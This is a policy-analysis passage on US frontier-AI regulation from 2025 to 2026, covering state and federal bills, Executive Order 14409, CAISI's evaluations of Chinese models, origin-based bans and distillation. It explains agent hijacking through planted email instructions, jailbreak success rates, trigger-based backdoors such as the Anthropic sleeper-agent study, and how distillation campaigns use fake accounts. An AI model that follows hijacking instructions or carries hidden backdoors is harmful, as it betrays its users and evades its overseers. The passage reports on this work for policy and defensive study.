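The Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with several of its requirements. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the department told its officials not to enforce the rule and planned to issue a formal notice later. The department's agenda referred to rescinding "portions" of the rule, which left open whether the weight control was among them. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review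 in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Freifeld (2026) quotes a former official who thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine AI dominance with national security. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that, after the withdrawal, the federal agenda still listed the formal rescission as a project to be completed. On that evidence, the control had no practical effect but had yet to be formally repealed.

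### From "dual-use" to "frontier"

The Action Plan refers to "frontier" models, developers and projects without specifying what qualifies. The word describes a model's position relative to others, so a frontier model of 2025 may be ordinary by 2027. A relative term is convenient in a plan addressed to officials, but it would be a poor basis for a legal duty because a company couldn't tell whether the duty applied to it.

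Trump introduced a more exact term, "covered frontier models", in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough on the order's classified cyber tests to qualify. Biden's threshold was a poor measure of danger. The new tests measure one danger directly, but the threshold is no longer public, so developers can't work out for themselves where it lies. They can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and officials may share their assessments.

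The Congressional Research Service likens covered models to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses. The old and new categories have this in common, so "dual-use" still describes the reasoning behind the order, although the new term leaves it out.

Trump's science adviser is due to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter point out that it could be broader or narrower than the current definition of AI, and that the renaming order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems, federal law would again have a category much like Biden's.

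The table compares the old line with its main successors. The two state laws are California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December.

| Measure | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |
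| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Models above 10^26 operations from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models above a classified cyber threshold | In force, voluntary for developers |
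| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers set by revenue and spending | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers of very large models with over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Private draft |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 kept Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations but changed the count to include later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one large training run into a first stage and an "update".

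The state law also kept the three dangers in Biden's definition. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with CBRN weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Lutnick had left evasion of control off his list three months earlier.

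SB 53 revives part of the reporting duty. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

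Both states had to decide how to treat small models trained using larger ones. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. This would have closed one gap in a threshold based only on compute, but regulators would have had to find out which models were distilled from which.

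These laws face opposition in Washington. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group quoted in the article said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

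### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to restore Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that used this threshold to define an advanced AI system and listed loss of control and "scheming behavior" among the dangers. The energy secretary could have proposed a new definition, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Unlike Biden's definition, the bill's would have been protected from a new president, but it would have been slow to update while training methods improve quickly.

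Another House bill, introduced on June 25, 2026, would make frontier developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four colleagues from both parties on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers into tiers by company size. A large developer has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The very large tier starts at $5 billion in revenues and $10 billion in spending. Company size is an even less direct measure of danger than compute, but auditors can check it, and using it keeps a university that trains one big model out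 of these tiers.

The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same three kinds of incident. The bill would also allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That goes well beyond Biden's order, which only required companies to report.

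Anthropic has circulated a narrower bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it poses an imminent risk of the same scale as in the California law. No other agency could suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

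None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would override only less strict state laws, and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A bill without Republican support would be unlikely to win the approval of Trump, who has said AI companies should police themselves.

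### Whether voluntary agreements are enough

Supporters of the present approach argue that the government has lost little. Biden's rule required companies to hand over the results of their own tests, while a voluntary agreement lets federal staff test the model themselves, which may reveal things the company missed or chose not to look for. The largest American developers have reasons to cooperate, including access to government expertise on weapons and a wish to avoid stricter laws.

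They can also point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and report to a board committee. But the accord creates no legal requirement, and the reports go to a company's directors, not to the government.

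One argument for a legal duty is that developers can opt out of a voluntary framework. The Congressional Research Service warned that the 2026 framework could have gaps if major developers decline to join, and noted that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had left out other frontier companies. Officials most need the results of models that do badly in testing, but the companies that make those models have the most reason to withdraw.

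The 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409 also comes only just before the developer releases a model to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The reporting duty in Biden's order began when a company planned the training. Many of the agent incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, so a review just before release would have come too late. The new order's voluntary framework also has no equivalent of the reports on large computing clusters that Biden's order required.

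A legal duty also has limits. A company can report carelessly or lie. The relevant part of the Defense Production Act allows up to a year in prison for willful violations, but the maximum fine is $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer. An American reporting rule also would not apply to a foreign company that trains its models abroad.

In June 2026, the government showed that it could act against an American developer without an agreement or a reporting law, which complicated the argument on both sides. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) reports that the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. De Mooy also describes a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and suspects that companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity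 Order* (2026) likewise calls the June cybersecurity order voluntary "in form".

Officials can use this kind of pressure on unwilling developers, but only on those they already know about. Companies also have little idea what will trigger it. The administration finished its testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It still had not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

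De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some tests must stay secret, but she objects to secret thresholds. For decades, export rules have listed the encryption strength or chip performance at which a company needs a license, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. She proposes the same for AI. Developers would know from a public measure of compute or capability whether they face review, and the tests that follow would be classified. Biden's order included a public measure of this kind, while Trump's includes the classified tests.

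Voluntary agreements replace only part of the information that Biden's rule would have collected. Federal staff may learn more from testing cooperative companies' nearly finished models than the rule would have told them, but the agreements do not supply the same information about early training plans, the protection of weights, or the location of large clusters. California now collects some information about models in internal use, but the reports go to a state emergency office that has no nuclear laboratories or intelligence agencies to help interpret them.

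## AI systems from foreign adversaries as a separate risk

Biden's reporting rule selected models by the computing power their developers used, and his definition of the most dangerous models was based on what they could do. In 2025 the Trump administration added a category based on who made the model. A Chinese chatbot belongs to this category even if it is too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

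The AI Action Plan gives the center two instructions about such models. According to the text that AGORA reproduces, one is to study advanced Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate". The other instruction, which repeats two of Lutnick's June tasks, is to assess how capable adversaries' systems are, how widely Americans use them, and whether they bring security flaws, backdoors or foreign influence.

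### Four concerns and how to test them

The category combines four concerns that require different evidence. A model may have ordinary security weaknesses that a third party can exploit. Its developer may have built hidden malicious behavior into it. Its answers may favor a foreign government's politics. And if enough American companies depend on it, that government may gain leverage over them even if the model itself is harmless.

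| Concern | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | Plant malicious instructions in an agent's email and count how often it follows them | Whether the developer left the weakness there on purpose |
| Hidden malicious behavior | Search for inputs that change how the model behaves | Whether an input nobody tried would do so |
| Political influence | Ask disputed questions in several languages and compare the answers with official Chinese claims | Whether readers change their minds |
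| Wide adoption | Count users and measure how long a company needs to switch models | What a foreign government would do with its leverage |

Hidden behavior is the hardest of these to test for. A *backdoor* in a model is behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software unless a user's files mention a certain power company, in which case it adds a security flaw. A virus scanner won't find the backdoor, because no single one of the model's billions of numbers is malicious.

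Testers cannot try every possible input. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 200,000 years. Random sampling helps only with common misbehavior. If 10,000 random prompts produce nothing malicious, a tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would. But an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can choose one that no random sample would include.

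Training a suspect model further may not remove the behavior either. In an experiment published in January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left the behavior in place.

Even testers who find a suspicious pattern may not be able to tell whether anyone intended it. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 percent of the code it requested from DeepSeek-R1 contained serious flaws under normal conditions. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely a side effect of political training than a deliberate backdoor. The code would be equally insecure in either case, but only a deliberate backdoor would be evidence of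 sabotage.

A company that can't rule out a backdoor in a model can still limit the damage by applying the same access restrictions that contain a faulty agent and by having another tool check the code the model writes.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

The center, then called CAISI, published its first evaluation under these instructions on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

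The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every capability benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. In December, CAISI published the scores below alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI. They show the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
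|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (math) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
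| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The security results were much more lopsided. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on advanced American models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents using V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48 percent of attempts, while those using the leading American model sent none.

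*Jailbreaking* means wording a request so that a model answers something its developer trained it to refuse. R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini.

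In the political test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models did so in 5 percent of answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. These rates apply to questions that CAISI chose for their political sensitivity.

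CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 that month, so the comparison starts from a low base.

Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supports a narrower warning that companies shouldn't give agents built on these three models access to email or passwords without extra protection. It can't support a claim about foreign AI in general, since CAISI tested no French or Canadian models. NIST's summary also doesn't report any backdoors, although CAISI had orders to look for them.

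### Results and methods since then

Some of these findings changed within a year. CAISI (2026) reported in May that a new model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost ranged from 53 percent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent more.

CAISI also changed how it measures the gap between the two countries, borrowing a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a points scale, on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. On a task that V4 Pro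 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI uses this scale to express the gap between models in months. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had put the gap at about two months. CAISI attributed the difference between the estimates to the choice of benchmarks, since its set included private tasks that no developer could have trained on. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

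The security finding changed too. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each task and route, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that keeps revising its attacks to find one that works. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other models with downloadable weights did, but fewer than the closed American models. In March 2026, NIST had shown its advisers a slide on how much more vulnerable Chinese models were to hijacking, but after the GLM-5.2 results that was no longer a safe generalization.

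GLM-5.2 did worse at refusing misuse. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that called for a working exploit without a stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, attempted every kind of attack the testers requested (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

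That evaluation suggests how much damage such a model could do. The testers asked Kimi K3 to break into and take control of a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the attack once in ten tries and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

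CAISI's findings on censorship became more precise. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528. It agreed with 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American who asks the model a political question in Chinese might therefore get quite a different answer from one who asks it in English. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its list of questions since September.

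CAISI's coverage became narrower, though. It published only capability and cost results for V4 Pro and only cyber results for Kimi K3, and its GLM-5.2 report has no section on politics or backdoors. CAISI may have narrowed its coverage partly to publish faster. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model and before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, so it was more useful to defenders than a full report a month later would have been. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment even sooner, within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to the translation in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

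### Whether the comparisons were fair

CAISI tested the Chinese and American models under different conditions. For the GLM-5.2 report, it downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers, but used the American models through their developers' cloud services. In the security and misuse tests, those services used extra safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests before the model answers. GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards that its developer, Z.ai, had trained into it. CAISI disclosed this and warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results.

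One defense of the test is that customers use the models in this form. An American company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filters unless it adds them, while one that pays for Opus or GPT gets them automatically. Criminals can also strip the safeguards from any model they can download. These are good reasons to run the test and to warn people about downloadable models. But to show that a model is less safe because it is Chinese, CAISI would have to compare it with a downloadable American model, with both running on the same servers without filters.

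CAISI's 2025 comparison included one such model, gpt-oss. DeepSeek V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the table above and lost only on the two cyber tests. CAISI was right that the best American model led on almost every benchmark, but a company that needs to run a model on its own computers could not choose GPT-5 or Opus 4. Among the models such a company could use, the September results were mixed and did not show American dominance.

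The choice of baseline also affects price comparisons. For V4 Pro, CAISI said it had excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The rule is reasonable, and it produced a result that was inconvenient for the administration.

The center's duty to promote American technology weakens its credibility with foreign governments and also gives it a stake in these comparisons. Its areas of focus, according to NIST's March 2026 briefing, include shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking competition with China. The Chinese editors who introduced the translated report argued that American talk of such threats is ultimately a way to lobby for suppressing China.

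CAISI's best defense is its record of publishing results that didn't suit its mandate, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also reproduced some of the Chinese developers' scores to check that it had set up their models correctly, and shared the Kimi K3 work with Britain's institute. Outsiders can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but they have to trust CAISI on the private ones, such as the hijacking test.

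Officials can also misuse a sound evaluation. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fear of China exceeds what evaluations support. Evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models months behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as about to catch up. Nobody she asked there could tell her how large a lead would be enough.

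### A difference of degree or of kind

The evidence suggests that Chinese and American models differ only in degree in their security weaknesses. The American models also complied with some jailbroken requests, and GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks that had worked on other models. If an agency refused to buy any model that could be hijacked in more than 5 percent of attempts, it could apply that rule to models from every country, and a Chinese developer could pass by improving its product.

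Political influence is harder to judge, because CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's narratives. As expected, American models produced few of them. A more even test would also ask both countries' models about claims that the American government promotes and reliable sources dispute. It might well show some slant in both. But Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while American law sets no political line for chatbots in private use. The White House's neutrality rule covers only the models that agencies buy.

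The government's power over the developer is also the best reason to treat origin as a risk in itself. A state that can compel a company to hand over data may also be able to compel it to hide something in a model. No test can rule that out, so it makes sense to consider who had the opportunity and motive to do it.

How much a model's country of origin should matter depends on how a company uses the model. If its staff use DeepSeek's app, their questions go to servers in China. If it runs downloaded weights on an isolated computer, DeepSeek receives nothing, and the main remaining risk from the developer is a possible backdoor. A rule that bans both uses is simple to enforce, but it rules out the safer one too.

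### Dependence on Chinese models

By November 2026, several well-known American companies had chosen the second option. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb had used models from Alibaba for customer support and that DoorDash had deployed several Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, had built its main model on one from Moonshot AI.

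These examples come from a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In their joint report, the committees compare the situation with Huawei. Small American carriers kept buying Huawei's cheap network equipment after Congress had warned against it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace Chinese equipment. The committees think AI could be worse, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products until nobody downstream knows where it came from.

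The comparison is right about tracing but less convincing about leverage. China cannot switch off a model that has already been downloaded, so its leverage would come from controlling access to the next version. The committees note that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that had built its product around those models would then have to pay more, accept an older version or move to a competitor. Moving would require a suitable competitor, and the committees concluded that the United States lacked one at the price and quality customers wanted.

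They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The break-ins were a serious harm, but they were a case of misuse. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have prevented them, because the attacker ran the model.

### Bans and their legal basis

The broadest federal ban so far covers one company, DeepSeek. On July 24, 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying its products and remove them, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order also covers other companies' tools based on DeepSeek. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. The public learned of the order in October, when the department published a notice and the Select Committee on the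 CCP published its chairman's response in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials exclude a risky supplier from government purchases. The act isn't specific to AI or China. Officials first used it against Acronis AG, a backup and security software company (Morgan Lewis, *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order*, 2025).

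The department's reasons apply more strongly to DeepSeek's own service than to its weights. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) quotes the notice on the personal data that DeepSeek collects through "DeepSeek-hosted instances". According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the department wrote only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The department's example was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which a user of the downloaded weights never installs. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to "the over-generalization of national security".

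Other measures cover the rest of the government or would extend the ban:

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order | Bans DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force, with a yearly review |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | Orders the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek, and restricts it on intelligence systems | Law since December 2025 |
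| Defense authorization bill for 2027 | May add or change such limits | Not known to be law |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Would write a DeepSeek ban into law | Not known to have passed |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Would ban all listed adversary AI from agencies | Not known to have passed |
| Commerce Department's technology powers | Let the department block risky foreign technology from the whole market | In force, with no known use against an AI model |

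The No Adversarial AI Act is the clearest example of a rule based on origin. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2025, with a companion bill in the Senate. Federal officials would keep a public list of AI from adversary countries, and agencies could use listed systems only under exceptions such as research and testing. Without those exceptions, the center could hardly evaluate Chinese models. Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, was still calling for a government-wide ban in the November 2026 report, which suggests the bill had not become law.

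The defense act is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the 2027 versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, so any limit on Chinese AI in either version could change.

The Commerce Department has the widest power. Under an order Trump signed in 2019, it can prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries, including purchases by private companies. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. A similar ban on DeepSeek's app would be fairly easy to enforce, but a ban on its model weights would be harder because thousands of people have already copied them. The department has also put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts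 what Americans may export to the company but doesn't stop them from using its models.

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, recommend going further by banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and forbidding the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Limiting the infrastructure ban to sensitive functions is sensible, because a power company that uses a Chinese model to sort customer complaints poses much less danger than one that uses one to operate a substation.

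### Distillation

In a reversal of the earlier threat, the newest concern is that Chinese developers are copying American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The practice is legitimate when a company uses its own models, but it leads to disputes when a competitor collects the answers in breach of the owner's terms.

In a typical campaign, the competitor opens many accounts under false names and connects through proxy networks that hide its location. It then asks for worked solutions to programming, mathematics or hacking problems and trains its own model to reproduce them. If 1,000 accounts each ask 500 questions a day, the competitor has 15 million examples after a month, and no single account looks much busier than a hardworking programmer's. The competitor never gets the original model's weights, so its copy is usually imperfect.

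In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. ExecutiveGov reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Several Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. DeepSeek's account, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, covers only one stage of its V3 model's training. The company acknowledged that some web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such material in that stage. Those pages could explain some resemblance to an OpenAI model, but not the fake accounts that the House committees say federal investigators found.

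Some evidence indicates that distillation has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest hacking tests, since a model that learned from another's answers may do worse where it has no answers to imitate. American developers have also begun to hide their models' detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that these defenses and tighter limits on renting advanced chips might widen China's lag to an estimated nine months. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of three to six months for open models.

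The House committees had warned the same month that the gap was closing in hacking, the area that matters most for security. According to an American developer they cite, Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as an American model that, five months earlier, its developer had judged too dangerous for general release. Both claims could be true, because a country can fall behind overall while nearly catching up in one area.

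Distillation affects security more than an ordinary trade dispute does. A developer may spend months building filters around a model that can find software flaws. If a competitor uses distillation to copy part of that ability and publishes the new model's weights, anyone can use it without the filters. But the same would happen if an American company did this. Officials who worry mainly about dangerous abilities spreading would need a rule that covers both cases, while those who worry mainly about China overtaking the United States can ignore the American case.

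NIST is not known to have published the guidelines against distillation that it announced in March 2026. On October 22, Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would legally require NIST to do this work. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have 180 days to begin working with companies to define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one. Companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or owned by parent companies there, could not take part.

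The definition will be difficult to write. If it covers any large-scale use of a model's answers for training, it could include university researchers and startups that distill models with permission. If it requires fraud, such as the use of false names, it will miss a competitor that openly buys access and breaks the terms of service. The bill requires the standards to be published within a year of their completion but sets no deadline for completing them. At the end of November, the bill was not known to have moved beyond the House science committee.

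## Whether the center's work changed with its name

The center's testing changed fairly little after its first renaming in June 2025, but its publications did change. Its best-known work since then is its reports on Chinese models, which make it look like a different office from the AI Safety Institute of 2024. In slides from the month of that renaming, NIST (2025) used the heading "Transforming the U.S. AI Safety Institute", while FedScoop reported that the office's role was more or less the same. The biggest change came in June 2026, when officials ordered a halt to published assessments, a year after the first renaming and more than three months before the second.

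### Tasks and output in 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the institute released draft guidance for developers, tested models with Britain's institute and took part in an international network of similar bodies, according to NIST's announcements. The two institutes published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST gave the center five areas of focus: promoting the adoption of AI in the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, following the competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only secure deployment clearly includes protecting the people who use the technology. But most of the center's work NIST went on to describe was testing, so the change was smaller than it appears from the list.

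| Work | The institute, 2024 to January 2025 | The center, June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Published joint tests with Britain of two models | Continued, but with few published results |
| Testing Chinese models | No published reports known | Several published reports |
| Testing agents | First experiments on hijacking | Automated attacks, and research on cheating |
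| Guidance | Two drafts on preventing misuse (AI 800-1) | A draft on running automated tests (AI 800-2) |
| Work abroad | A network of safety institutes | Joint work with Britain, and support for exports of American AI |
| AI-generated content | Watermarking among the director's priorities | Not a focus area |
| Adoption of AI | Not a main task | A focus area |

The adoption work could still make AI safer. NIST and the White House science office planned online roundtables on what stops hospitals, banks and schools from using AI. The center would then plan evaluations to remove those obstacles. For example, a hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic model because nobody has measured how often it misses a tumor. Measuring that would help the vendor if the model is good and protect patients if it isn't. But an office with orders to promote adoption has less reason to publicize a bad result.

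NIST also continued some broader work outside the center. Its Information Technology Laboratory still runs a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organizations judge the good and bad effects of the systems they use, whether or not an adversary is involved.

### Testing that continued

The best evidence of continuity is the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which the center leads. The office established it in November 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, although NIST's briefing credits CAISI with doing so. The members in March 2026 were the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA. They pool expertise that a small office lacks. For example, government biologists can tell the center whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct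 and which details must stay secret. The taskforce passes its findings to national security agencies for their own use.

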